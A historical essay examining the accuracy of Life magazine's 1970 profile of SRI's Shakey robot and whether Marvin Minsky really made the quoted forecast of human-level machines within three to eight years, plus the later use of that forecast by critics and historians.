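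The 1971 system could have done more of it, but that system was not yet complete. Raphael and colleagues reported that from late 1969 until early 1971 they were mainly assembling the new computer hardware and designing and writing the main parts of its software, and that they started fitting the pieces together only afterwards. A complete live demonstration of the ramp task in 1970 is therefore doubtful, though not impossible. The old computer may still have been available for visitors, and there is some evidence that the new one, a PDP-10, was already partly working. A magazine caption that *Shakey* reproduces among its material from about 1970 describes a PDP-10 guiding the robot through a maze of obstacles.

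Perhaps a scientist typed a series of separate commands, including one to straighten the ramp, and Darrach mistook the result for a single train of thought. Or he may have combined a shorter live demonstration with what he saw in SRI's film of the 1969 system, *Shakey: A First Generation Robot*. No direct evidence supports either explanation, but both would explain how he got the ramp, the platform and the block right while describing a robot far more fluent than the one in the reports.

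The tour of the rooms is the least believable part. SRI adopted a model with several rooms and connecting hallways for the second system, partly to expand the robot's surroundings. In February 1972, fifteen months after the article, Raphael used nearly the same errand, "go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway", as his example of something Shakey's planner could not handle. The planner, STRIPS, needed a goal stated as a condition of the world, and its plans were straight lists of actions with no way to repeat a step for each new door. A programmer could have scripted such a tour by hand, but then Shakey would not have planned it.

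It was an old ambition at SRI, however. Maguire and Arnold (1967), in *Intelligent robots*, reported that Rosen wanted to take the cart out into the hallway one day and tell it to move a waste basket from room K-20 to room K-60, finding both rooms for itself. He stressed that this would be an advanced task and said he was not sure when it would happen. Darrach's opening scene reads much like Rosen's hope from three years earlier, presented as already achieved.

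### The claims compared with the record

| Claim in Life | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shakey pushed a ramp to a platform, rolled up it and pushed off a block | Photographs from October 1969 show the task | Accurate |
| It rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour | SRI's programmers wrote that it moved "very slowly"; no measured speed is known | Exaggerated |
| It stopped at every open door and inspected the room | Raphael still listed this as an unsolved planning problem in 1972 | False, unless scripted |
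| If somebody moved the platform, it found it again and carried on | The 1969 system did not check its progress; work on changing surroundings had not begun by 1972 | False |
| The task would tax a lively 4-year-old | Nobody is known to have made the comparison | Not checkable |
| It could work on the moon for months without direction from Earth | It needed flat floors, plain painted objects and a large computer within radio range | False |
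| It had five faculties, including an "ego" | Five parts of the software roughly correspond, but they were programs, not circuits | Exaggerated |
| A few more equations would let it recognize a familiar face every time | Its vision programs identified plain blocks, doorways and corners | False |
| Its brain held more than 7 million bits | The PDP-10 held 7,077,888 | Accurate for the new computer |
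| It had six small on-board motors | Two for the wheels and one each for pan, tilt, focus and iris | Accurate |
| It understood about 100 words of English | It accepted a small subset of English; no word count is known | Not checkable |
| With very little change it could work in warehouses, libraries and assembly lines | SRI had only recently begun to explore industrial uses in 1972 | Exaggerated |
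| "Ronald" Turing proved that a computer can process any kind of information | His name was Alan | False |

Four miles an hour is a brisk walk, and Darrach says that he and the scientist had to hurry to keep up. At that speed, a robot would have covered the 14.5-foot stretch of hallway in SRI's 1971 map in two and a half seconds. Rosen, quoted by the Computer History Museum, recalled a member of the team saying that Shakey "shakes like hell and moves around". It seems unlikely that the team would have sent it down a corridor at a walking pace with a television camera on top.

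The comparison with a 4-year-old is odd because the platform, by Darrach's account, was only a foot high. A lively child would have climbed onto it and pushed the block off without using the ramp, so the task was a puzzle only for something on wheels. It would be fairer to compare Shakey with a child who had to get a wagon onto the platform, but there is no reason to think anyone at SRI tried that.

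Darrach's sentence about the moon opens with a large qualification, "Armed with the right devices and programmed in advance with basic instructions". Shakey had no arm, although the original design had included retractable ones, so it would have needed new machinery to drill cores, gather rocks and lay planks over crevices. To work "without a single beep of direction from the earth", it would also have had to take its computer along. The article doesn't make clear whose claim this is. The preceding sentence reports that Rosen, Nilsson and Raphael believed Shakey was capable of "far more sophisticated routines". The moon sentence has no attribution, and a reader would naturally take it as more of what they told Darrach.

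They may well have talked about space. Some of ARPA's money reached the project through NASA, and a new NASA contract began on 8 October 1970, six weeks before the article came out. According to the caption about the obstacle maze, scientists at the institute thought machines like Shakey "could someday" explore dangerous environments such as those on Mars. Darrach's version is much the same, but without the "someday" and with Shakey itself making the trip.

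Darrach's list of five faculties (sensation, reason, language, memory and ego) matches the robot's actual design. Raphael's description of the 1969 system includes a program that analyzed television pictures, a theorem prover, a translator from English into logic, several stored models of the room and an executive that ran the plan. These correspond one for one to the article's list, so somebody at SRI probably explained the design to Darrach, and either he or they gave the parts human names. But Darrach exaggerated how sophisticated the parts were and how well they worked together. He called them "systems of circuitry" with an inner core "resembling the central nervous system of human beings", and wrote that they merged "smoothly" and worked with "wonderful agility". The executive, the article's "ego", was a trivial program that could not notice a mistake, and Raphael complained that the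 system's parts fitted together badly. The robot kept separate models of the world that became inconsistent with one another, and the effort of fitting all the programs into the computer and getting them to communicate was becoming greater than the research itself.

Darrach's explanation of how the camera picture became an outline is also sound. The computer did look for sharp boundaries between light and dark areas and identify objects from a few edges. But he was wrong to suppose that recognizing faces was a small step further. The 1969 system needed few clues because it was designed for scenes containing only a few known kinds of object. As Raphael explained, if a scene must contain either a rectangular object or a triangular one, the program need only look for pairs of parallel lines. That shortcut doesn't help tell one face from another. The team wasn't working toward face recognition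 at the time, either. In the 1971 system, vision had shrunk to a few specialized routines for jobs such as locating an object or photographing a corner or doorjamb so that the robot could correct its estimate of where it was.

Darrach also overstated Shakey's ability to learn. He wrote that it was "learning to think by analogy" and that a slightly more advanced model with legs could work out how to use steps from its experience with ramps. The closest ability in the reports is storing generalized plans, which Raphael described in 1972 as a recent change. Reusing a stored plan for a different pair of rooms is useful, but it would not enable a program to apply its experience with ramps to steps unless somebody had first told it what steps were for.

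Darrach was reliable on things he could copy down, such as the number of motors, the size of the memory and the parts of the system, though he got Turing's first name wrong. His errors were mostly about what the robot did in motion and what it would soon be able to do.

One of his largest claims was that Shakey was "a historic achievement", and engineers and computer scientists have since agreed. Kuipers's *An Introduction* describes a gathering to celebrate the project's impact at an artificial intelligence conference in Austin in January 2015. IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone* reports a later ceremony that honored Shakey as the first mobile, intelligent robot.

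### SRI's own publicity and the response to the article

Some of the exaggeration originated at SRI. The project grew out of a December 1965 proposal titled "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance", which *Shakey* quotes at length. It promised a program that would ultimately produce machines for missions "presently considered to require human intelligence". The long-range goal, set for 1970 to 1980, was automata that could gather, process and transmit information in a hostile environment. According to the proposal, such machines might, among other things, conceive and carry out their own experiments and remember their past actions so as to change their behavior. A journalist who took the proposal as a description of what Shakey could do in 1970 would have written something close to the Life article.

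But it was a request for money and described the intended end of a long program. When the researchers described the robot they already had, they were usually careful. Rosen told Maguire and Arnold that SRI was after a "somewhat autonomous" machine that "trots around and does simple tasks", and that nobody really knew how to represent the real world in a computer. Raphael's lecture is frank about nearly every weakness of the 1969 system. He was still hopeful about applications, but his hopes were much more modest than sending Shakey to work in a library. He thought that adding "even the most trivial aspects" of perception and decision-making to factory machines could very quickly make them much more valuable.

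The team was less careful to avoid treating the robot as a person. According to a caption in Life, the scientists "offhandedly" called it "he", and one of them said they had discussed creating a female Shaky. This is plausible, because their technical reports use similar language. One passage explains that Shakey can turn "his body" and tilt "his head", and another, on the map of the seven rooms, describes what Shakey "knows" about where he might meet new objects. This was convenient shorthand among colleagues who knew what the programs did, but Darrach used the same language for readers who did not, and added a nervous system and an ego. If Darrach quoted him correctly, an unnamed SRI scientist added to the exaggeration by describing the feeling of being "hunted by an intelligent machine", when the robot of 1970 could hardly have hunted anyone.

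The team's reaction to the article is poorly documented. No protest to the magazine from Rosen, Nilsson or Raphael in the months after publication has come to light, nor has any letter about the robot in Life's December 1970 issues. Raphael did not mention the article in his lecture, which opens with the story of the Golem and a joke that Minsky was rumored to be among those claiming descent from the rabbi who made it. Leaving the article out of a technical lecture does not show that he approved of it, and people who depended on government contracts may have been reluctant to argue in public with a magazine that had just called their work historic.

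SRI has since come to accept the headline, and notes on its own page about the robot, without correction, that Life called Shakey the "first electronic person". In the article, Darrach attributes the phrase to a young SRI scientist who, he writes, showed no sign of joking.

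## Did Minsky say what the article quotes him as saying?

Raphael did eventually complain about the article, including its quotations. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reprints what Raphael told Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI. Raphael said SRI was switching computers the whole time Darrach was there and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said many of the direct quotations "were imaginary or completely out of context".

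If Raphael remembered correctly, Darrach pieced together the errand with the block from talk, photographs or SRI's film, and invented the gooseflesh he described. SRI's reports on the change of computers fit this version. It damages Darrach's credibility far more than his small factual slips do, because a writer who claims to have seen something he didn't may also have invented quotations. But Raphael complained both of imaginary quotations and of quotations taken out of context, and someone did say the words in the second kind. He did not specify which quotations he meant, and nothing suggests that he was present when Minsky talked to Darrach.

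### What Minsky denied

McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, reports that the article left Minsky "so exercised" that he wrote a long rebuttal and denied quotations attributed to him, but the passage that Muehlhauser reprints does not specify which ones. She already blamed "scurrilous publicity" for Shakey's fame in the book's table of contents when it first appeared in 1979, nine years after the article.

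Daniel Crevier's 1993 history, *AI*, is more specific. It quotes the forecast, then says that Minsky vehemently denied it when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky denied it again in an interview about the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which he had been an adviser, saying the quotation was "made up". Stork (1998) printed the interview as "Scientist on the Set" in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection first published in 1997.

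Crevier's account and the interview both tie Minsky's denial to the forecast, and none of the three passages mentions the pets remark. McCorduck's plural could include it. A long rebuttal could have covered everything Darrach attributed to Minsky, but it could also have omitted the pets remark.

These accounts are less independent than they look, because all of them rest on Minsky's word and Crevier may have learned of the letter from McCorduck's book. McCorduck was also fond of the people she wrote about. In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) counts Minsky among four "founding fathers" of the field, "American geniuses all of them", whom she had known over half a century. Her sympathy may have made her quick to believe him, but it is a poor reason to think that she imagined a document.

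If Minsky wrote his rebuttal as soon as he saw the article, he wasn't disowning a failed prediction, because its earliest date was still three years away. He had other reasons to be upset. Darrach had made him look rash in front of his colleagues, and had quoted him as saying publicly that officials at the Pentagon, which helped fund his laboratory, did not understand his warnings. Minsky might have disowned a real quote for these reasons, but he would have been at least as angry about a false one, so his motives don't help much in deciding whether he said it.

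In the 1997 interview, with the benefit of hindsight, Minsky described his earlier outlook as "realism" and summed it up with McCarthy's quip that with really hard work there would be an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". The earliest version Muehlhauser found from McCarthy, "five to 500 years", dates from 1977, and he found no sign of Minsky repeating it before 1981. The two men may have thought this way in 1970, but there is no record of it.

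Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, had asked him whether computers would speak coherently by that year. He said he had answered that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well, and he pointed out that this had proved true. Yet in 1967, while Kubrick was still making the film, Minsky published a far more confident prediction. A rebuttal from 1970 would therefore be much better evidence than anything he said about the matter in old age.

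Nobody seems to have the rebuttal. Muehlhauser ended his study by asking whether anyone still had a copy and what it said. No reply from Darrach or Life has been found either. Their silence isn't an admission, because "issued" may only mean that Minsky sent the letter to colleagues, in which case the magazine may never have received it.

### What his colleagues made of the timetable

The only objections to the date that survive from 1970 are in the article itself, where colleagues call Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful" and ask for fifteen years. If those conversations took place, they are mild evidence that the quotation is genuine, because these people knew Minsky and, in Darrach's telling, none of them said he couldn't have made the forecast. But Darrach is the only witness to both the forecast and the replies, so anyone who distrusts his account of the forecast has reason to distrust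 his account of the replies too.

Others in the field certainly had short timetables. Muehlhauser quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as writing in 1988 that McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible goal" of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would match and then overtake the best human minds around 1978, the last year allowed by the forecast in Life. By 1970 Good had moved his guess to about 1994, give or take ten years.

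The mood at MIT was similar, and it lasted for some time after the article. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, told McCorduck that he had visited the laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found it in a state of "explosive growth". General-purpose intelligence did not seem far off then, but the problems looked harder when he joined as a graduate student a few years later. In his *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition* of the laboratory's early memos, Minsky admitted that its members had assumed their work was so likely to be new that there was "little need for caution". He was talking about reading other people's papers and double-checking results, but the habit could easily extend to predictions. A visitor in 1970 could well have heard somebody at MIT say that human-level machines were a few years away, but it is harder to believe that Minsky said so in earnest and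 without conditions.

### The timetable and his other statements

Minsky wrote or spoke about the date on several other occasions. His best-known popular article of the period, "Artificial Intelligence", appeared in Scientific American in September 1966, and his textbook *Computation* followed a year later. He returned to the subject in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), after the optimism of the 1960s had faded. Snarkmarket's *Old Man Minsky* (2007) reproduces the passage on timing from an interview he gave to Discover magazine in early 2007, when he was 79.

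| Year | Occasion | What he said about timing | Latest date this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Statement quoted by Muehlhauser | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime" | None fixed; Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1966 | Scientific American | Hard to say how close the field was to programs that could really improve themselves | None |
| 1967 | *Computation*, quoted by Muehlhauser | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Roughly the mid-1990s |
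| 1970 | Life, as Darrach quotes him | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1978 |
| 1982 | Minsky in AI Magazine | A long time before machines were as smart as people | None |
| 2007 | Discover interview | Three to five years to build the machine described in his new book, given five good programmers | 2012, if he got them |

The forecast in Life differs sharply from what Minsky published before and after it. If he meant it, he must have cut his estimate from a generation to at most eight years between 1967 and 1970. The most likely reason for such a change would be the work of Terry Winograd, a student at MIT who was developing a program to converse in ordinary English about imaginary blocks on a table. The program impressed people who saw it, but Minsky's two-year plan for nursery rhymes suggests that he still expected slow progress. In his Turing Award lecture,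 published in April 1970, he mainly complained that computer scientists cared too much about formal theory and offered some ideas about how children learn mathematics, so the lecture doesn't help settle whether he had changed his estimate.

Printed statements are an imperfect test because people are often bolder in conversation, as Minsky certainly was. At a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, he argued with John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who had given a skeptical lecture on computers. Minsky told him that the IBM 704, already several years old, "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had a larger memory. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

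Minsky's claim about a 1950s computer was startling, but he qualified it by opening the sentence with "Although I doubt it" and attaching a condition about memory. Without those two phrases, he appears to be announcing that human-level intelligence could run on equipment already in the building. He gave no date in the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, which is why Pierce asked for one.

The 2007 interview is even closer to the forecast in Life. Minsky wanted to build the design described in his book *The Emotion Machine*, a system that would switch between different ways of thinking and learn about its own thinking to get better at solving problems. He said he thought he could do it in three to five years with five good programmers. He did not promise that the machine would grease a car or play office politics, but this was a short timetable for something that sounds very like a thinking machine.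 The magazine that ran the interview made the project sound grander by telling readers that he had a plan for "superhuman robot servants". A hurried writer could have turned that conversation into the Life quotation with very few changes. The interview took place 37 years after the Life article, however, so it is evidence of how Minsky talked but not of what he told Darrach.

### Rapid self-improvement

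The rest of the forecast, in which the machine educates itself and surpasses people, agrees much better with what Minsky published. He wrote in the 1966 article that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, a rapid evolutionary process would begin, and the world would not be the same afterward. Good had already published the same idea in 1959, writing that a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion". Minsky would have needed no prompting to talk about self-improving machines when Darrach came to MIT.

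Darrach quotes Minsky in Life as saying that a machine would reach genius level in a few months and have powers beyond calculation a few months later. Minsky gave no such schedule in his other writings. In 1982 he wrote that researchers still didn't know how to make their programs improve themselves in interesting ways. He kept the idea, though, and in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novella *True Names*, published in the early 1980s, he called it the "ultimate risk" that "greedy, lazy master-minds" would one day design programs that made themselves more and more powerful.

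The quotation's agreement with Minsky's 1966 Scientific American article is limited support for Darrach, because he could have taken the idea of rapid self-improvement from the article and written it into the quotation. Profile writers read up on their subjects before interviews, and the article was the obvious place to start. A match with something Minsky wrote only after 1970 would be stronger evidence, because Darrach could not have copied it.

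### Loss of control

The article also matches Minsky's own writing on the subject of control. According to Darrach, Minsky thought it would be hard to guarantee that machines served people's interests, since people could not guarantee that their own decisions did. Minsky made almost the same argument at greater length more than a decade later, in the *True Names* afterword. He wrote that people seldom know exactly what they want and are bad at putting it into words, so a machine that carries out their wishes may harm them. He added that a slight accident of careless design would be enough for very powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of people's. Darrach's own sentence about a computer that puts efficiency before ethics is so close to this that he seems to have got the idea from Minsky.

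Minsky had already raised the possibility of losing control of machines in a 1966 Scientific American article. The IEEE Computer Society reprints the end of the article among his sayings, without naming the source. He wrote that it is unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He added that intellectually superior beings would utterly change human activities and aspirations, even if people kept "some sort of control" over them, "assuming that we would want to".

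The pets remark goes further than this passage. Life quotes Minsky as saying that people might never recover control and would survive only because the machines permitted it, whereas in 1966 he left open whether people would keep control and did not mention survival. Still, the remark would be in character for someone who had written the 1966 passage.

The words "assuming that we would want to" also fit the rather cheerful way Minsky talks about human defeat in Life. He never seems to have found the prospect purely frightening. In 1982 he wrote that people were lucky they could leave later generations to decide whether to build machines better than themselves. In a 1994 Scientific American article, he wrote that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He was more worried in the *True Names* afterword. Still, Darrach, who was looking for a haunted Prometheus, may have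 heard more dread than Minsky felt.

### The joke about pets

Minsky liked to use numbers for comic effect, and the figures in the following two examples should not be treated as forecasts. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan describes a day in 1993 when Minsky told him that with a good enough brain scanner one could watch every neuron in a person's head "for 1,000 years" and then say exactly what happens whenever that person says "blue". In another interview, reprinted in Afflictor's *Could You Get Machines To The Point*, Minsky joked that a jealous machine might be five minutes away.

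The pets remark sounds like a joke of the same sort, and there is some evidence that Minsky told it more than once. American Heritage (2001) quotes him as saying "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets" and links this to his 1967 prediction. The joke is harsher than the one in Life, where machines might at least keep people as pets. If he really said it in 1967, he was using the image three years before Darrach visited him, and was willing to put a short timetable on it, at least as a joke.

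But American Heritage doesn't give a source for the line. It looks like the two Life quotations combined, with the date from one and the pets from the other, and thirty years of retelling could easily have produced it. It would be unwise to rely on it until somebody finds it in a source printed before November 1970.

In her 2019 memoir, McCorduck recalls that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, said more than forty years earlier that mature artificial intelligences would find people dull and might keep them as pets. Fredkin was a friend of Minsky's and took over Project MAC in 1971. He may have picked the joke up from Minsky or from Life, or Minsky may have picked it up from him. Either way, people in the group that Darrach visited made this kind of joke. That makes it more likely that Darrach heard it there and did not invent it, but a little less certain that he heard it from Minsky,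 particularly since he credited several other opinions only to "the men at Project MAC".

Darrach doesn't describe how Minsky delivered the pets remark, though he says that Minsky made the forecast "with quiet certitude" and was smiling when he compared the brain to a computer made of meat. Even as a joke, the remark may well have expressed a real opinion. But it deserves little trust as a literal prediction, as with the thousand years of brain scanning.

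### How a real conversation could have produced a false quotation

Most discussions of the forecast treat it as a choice between a rash scientist and a dishonest reporter. There are likelier explanations in between.

The simplest explanation is that Darrach dropped a condition. Minsky might have said that three to eight years would be enough if the money and programmers were available, or if the work on learning went well. His remarks in 1961 and 2007 were both conditional in this way. Many readers would consider the shortened version a fair summary, but Minsky could truthfully say he had never made that prediction.

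Darrach may also have joined two answers. In the printed quotation, Minsky gives the number of years, mentions an average human being, and continues, "I mean a machine that will be able to read Shakespeare". People say "I mean" when somebody has asked them to explain, so Darrach probably cut a question at that point. His question and the amount of conversation between the two sentences are unknown. Perhaps Minsky gave the number of years for a smaller goal, such as a program that could learn from children's stories, and listed the human abilities to describe a machine for which he had given no date.

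The article has a few signs that Darrach and Minsky spoke more than once. Darrach says that Minsky "recently told" him about the coming machine, and much later in the article that he "recently asked" Minsky whether the human brain was outmoded. He knew that the nursery-rhyme project had begun "this fall", so some of his information from MIT dates from September or later. Yet he gives Minsky's age as 42, and Minsky had turned 43 on 9 August. They may have first met before that birthday and spoken again in the fall, but Darrach could just as well have copied the age from an old press biography or got it wrong, so it is not a reliable way to date the interview.

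Darrach may also have taken a joke seriously. McCarthy's quip about four to four hundred years is funny because the range is useless, and Minsky later said that it expressed his own view. If Minsky had told Darrach something similar, Darrach might have wanted a date and kept only the low end. But nobody has found the quip before 1977, and "three to eight years" is an ordinary range with no joke in it.

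Finally, some of the wording sounds more like Darrach than Minsky. The lines about meat and about cutting off a country's food supply are short and concrete, and the first is close to one of Minsky's known sayings. But "Man's limited mind may not be able to control such immense mentalities" sounds like the surrounding prose, in which Darrach writes of "man's survival" and expects the social impact of computers to be "immense". So does the end of the forecast, with its "fantastic speed" and "incalculable" powers. TIME had praised Darrach as a phrasemaker, and a phrasemaker working from scribbled notes may improve a quotation without thinking of it as invention. Quotations can change even when copied from print. In Life the machine will "begin to educate itself", but Muehlhauser, a careful reader who had the article to hand, quotes it as "be able to educate itself".

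### The forecast

Much of the evidence supports Darrach's account. He put the forecast in quotation marks and described the setting and Minsky's tone of voice. He had interviewed people for a living for years, and Life's publisher employed researchers to check its writers' facts. Most of what the article attributes to Minsky also agrees with opinions he held before or afterward. If Darrach had invented all of it, it would probably not have matched what Minsky later wrote in his afterword to *True Names*.

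The magazine's fact-checking is weaker evidence for the quotation than one might hope. The researchers missed "Ronald" Turing, an error they could have caught with an encyclopedia. They could have confirmed a quotation only by looking at Darrach's notes or reading the words back to Minsky. If somebody had read the forecast back to him, he probably would not have been so astonished to find it in print.

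Minsky denied making the forecast, soon after publication according to Crevier, and his own published timescale was a generation. Raphael also alleged that the article contained imaginary quotations. No tape or notes are known to exist. This evidence makes it unlikely that Minsky seriously and unconditionally predicted a human-level machine by 1978. The best guess is that he mentioned a few years in connection with something, probably with an "if" attached, and that Darrach turned this into a flat prediction. Darrach is less likely to have invented the forecast outright, but that can't be ruled out after what Raphael said about the demonstration.

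Anyone who quotes the forecast should therefore say that it comes from *Life* and that Minsky denied saying it. Writers who want an example of his optimism can quote the sentence from *Computation*, which he wrote himself and never disowned.

### The pets remark

The evidence for the pets remark is better. The remark agrees with what Minsky had published in 1966 about superior machines and control, and with what he wrote later. It sounds like him, and a close colleague at MIT made the same joke. Above all, none of the known accounts of his denial mentions it. He lived for another 45 years while others kept quoting it, and had many chances to object.

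Darrach is still the only source for the remark. If he altered one quotation, he may have altered others, and the missing rebuttal may well address this one. The sentence before the joke, in which people survive "at their sufferance", is rather literary for conversation. Minsky probably did say something about machines keeping people as pets, with roughly the meaning Life gave it, but his exact wording is uncertain, as is whether he said it seriously.

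### Records that could settle the matter

Minsky's rebuttal would be the most useful document to find, because it would show which quotations he denied in 1970 and perhaps what he thought he had said instead. If he answered the other quotations one by one but left out the pets remark, that would come close to an admission. Copies could be among his own papers or those of the colleagues most likely to have received one, such as Papert, McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Raphael. McCorduck evidently knew of the rebuttal in the 1970s, so her research files for *Machines Who Think* might also contain a copy. Minsky may also have sent it to ARPA, since he had reason to worry about his sponsors' reaction.

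The rebuttal would give only Minsky's side. To find out what he said in the interview, somebody would need Darrach's notes, a tape, or the checked typescript from Life, on which a researcher might have marked the source of each quotation. Time Inc. gave its archive to the New-York Historical Society in 2015. If the file for the issue of 20 November 1970 survives there, it could also contain any letter Minsky sent to the editors and a draft of their reply.

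## What does the failed forecast show about predictions of AI?

No machine had the general intelligence of an average human being by 1978, the last year the forecast allowed, or by 1985, the deadline for the researchers who had told Darrach they needed fifteen years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes Crevier's judgment that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer" than it had ten years earlier. The forecast was wrong regardless of who made it or what form it took. Writers have used it ever since as evidence that AI researchers promise too much, and they usually conclude that people should discount what such researchers predict today.

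### Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking AI research since 1965, when he wrote a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation. Dreyfus (1972), in the introduction to *What Computers Can't Do*, cited the Life article as an example of what magazines were telling "the wide-eyed reader" about computers. But he altered the forecast, writing that "several distinguished computer scientists" predict the machine in "from three to fifteen years". Merging Minsky's dates with his colleagues' fifteen years gives the forecast until 1985 to come true, but it also makes Minsky's supposed opinion look widely shared.

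Dreyfus did not mention that Minsky had denied the quotation. He also left out Minsky's name, which is odd because he criticized Minsky by name in the next paragraph. He may have heard about the denial from Papert, whom he thanked for comments on the book, but he may equally have been saving space.

The forecast had not yet failed in 1972, because its earliest date was a year away. Dreyfus used it to show how inflated expectations had become, and blamed "the press and artificial-intelligence researchers such as Minsky". His example of a prediction that had already failed came from a talk Simon gave in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

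Dreyfus pointed out that nobody in the field had marked the tenth anniversary by comparing these predictions with the results. He also showed that W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority, had declared success too early. Ashby had praised a program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The program had proved the *pons asinorum*, a theorem schoolchildren learn, which says that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal.

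Dreyfus had a better source for Minsky's expectations than Life. In an October 1968 editorial for Science Journal, Minsky wrote that people might "before long" learn to set machines to work on improving their own ability to solve problems. Past a certain threshold, this could lead to "a spiral of acceleration" that would be hard to restrain. Minsky gave no number of years. The editorial makes it more likely that he told Darrach he was afraid "the spiral could get out of control", although Darrach could have read it himself.

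Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was the other well-known critic of the period. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* attacked the claims people made for AI. It is unclear whether he had the Life article in mind.

Weizenbaum had earlier put some of the blame on journalists. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) wrote that AI had merely "coughed" and that perhaps the press had "unduly amplified that cough". His concern was the idea that the brain is "merely a meat machine", a phrase he credited to an esteemed colleague, almost certainly Minsky. The Life profile had presented the same idea by calling the brain a computer made out of meat. Weizenbaum thought that seeing themselves this way harmed people, and that would be true whether or not the machines arrived within the predicted eight years.

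Weizenbaum could have used the forecast, which had failed five years earlier, when he reviewed a book by Feigenbaum and McCorduck in The New York Review of Books in 1983. Instead, his one example of computer enthusiasts' past boasts was Simon and Newell's statement, published in 1958, that machines able to think, learn and create already existed. The statement came from the same talk that Dreyfus had used, and nobody could blame a reporter for it because Simon and Newell had published it under their own names.

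### Funding cuts and lists of failed predictions

The failure of this forecast cannot have caused the AI funding cuts of the early 1970s, because the forecast still had five years to run when they began. Some of the histories that Muehlhauser consulted put the start of the first "AI winter", a period when money and interest dried up, at about 1973. ARPA cut its support around then, and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to stop funding AI research at all but two universities. Predictions of this kind may, however, have raised expectations that later hurt the field.

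Historians also have other explanations. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig date the "dose of reality" from 1966, when an official committee saw no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific text and the US government canceled its translation projects. They also say that Minsky and Papert's proofs about the limits of simple neural networks helped end funding for that line of research, so Minsky could also lower expectations. Nilsson mentions the Mansfield Amendment, which pushed ARPA toward research with a military purpose. But he thinks the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up, and he calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes".

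Crevier and McCorduck both discuss the Life article in their histories and report Minsky's denial. In *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, Jansen (2022) describes a half century of "extravagant forecasting" aimed partly at the agencies that paid for the research. She makes this case in her introduction without using the Life quotation.

Minsky's denial is easier to miss in shorter retellings. Wikipedia's article on the history of AI has long listed the forecast with earlier predictions by Simon, Newell and Minsky, and mentions only in a note that Minsky believed Life had misquoted him. Readers who copy the list can easily omit the note.

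*Marvin Minsky*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, cites an interview in Life but omits the dispute. It gives 1978 as the predicted date, which is fair because it allows the forecast its full eight years, and marks the case closed. According to the entry, the prediction "relied on rapid extensions of symbolic AI", meaning programs that reason with explicit facts and rules. That was the dominant method at MIT, but Darrach never reported how Minsky arrived at his number, so this explanation is a guess.

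Retellings have also changed other details. *This week in The History of AI*, on the website AIWS.net, put the quotation in a headline without the denial and described Darrach's subject as "Shakey the Dog".

Dreyfus (1992) eventually made his point better in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He contrasted Minsky's 1967 prediction that AI would take no more than a generation with Minsky's 1982 remark to a reporter that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on. American Heritage later used the 1982 remark to show how far the field had retreated. Dreyfus traced the trouble to attempts to make programs understand children's stories, which required more common sense than anyone knew how to supply. Darrach's article, which contained the forecast, had reported the start of such an attempt with nursery rhymes.

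### How typical was the forecast?

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether past overoptimism was a reason to think current projections were also too optimistic. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many predictions to read them in context. He also tried to work out how he would have reacted to the claims and the criticism at the time. He did not try to collect every forecast, and he describes the work as incomplete and unsystematic.

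Muehlhauser concluded that excitement about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some leading researchers expected them within a couple of decades. After about 1973, few experts discussed them as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring orders for computers. The scarcity of predictions after 1973 counts against the common belief that researchers have always said human-level AI was twenty years away.

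He also concluded that people exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions, and the Life forecast is one of his two main examples. He reprinted it with the doubts Darrach reported, and cited the denials and Darrach's factual errors as reasons to distrust the article.

His other example is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser argues that Simon may not have meant a human-level machine, because he went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services. This defense is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage means doing the work at which one is least outmatched, and people could have it even if machines were better at everything. Even in context, Simon's statement was a bold prediction that failed.

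Other prominent people were more cautious. In a 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He added that the period of cooperation before machines could think on their own might last 10 years or 500. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought in 1961 that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a type of computer that did not yet exist. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

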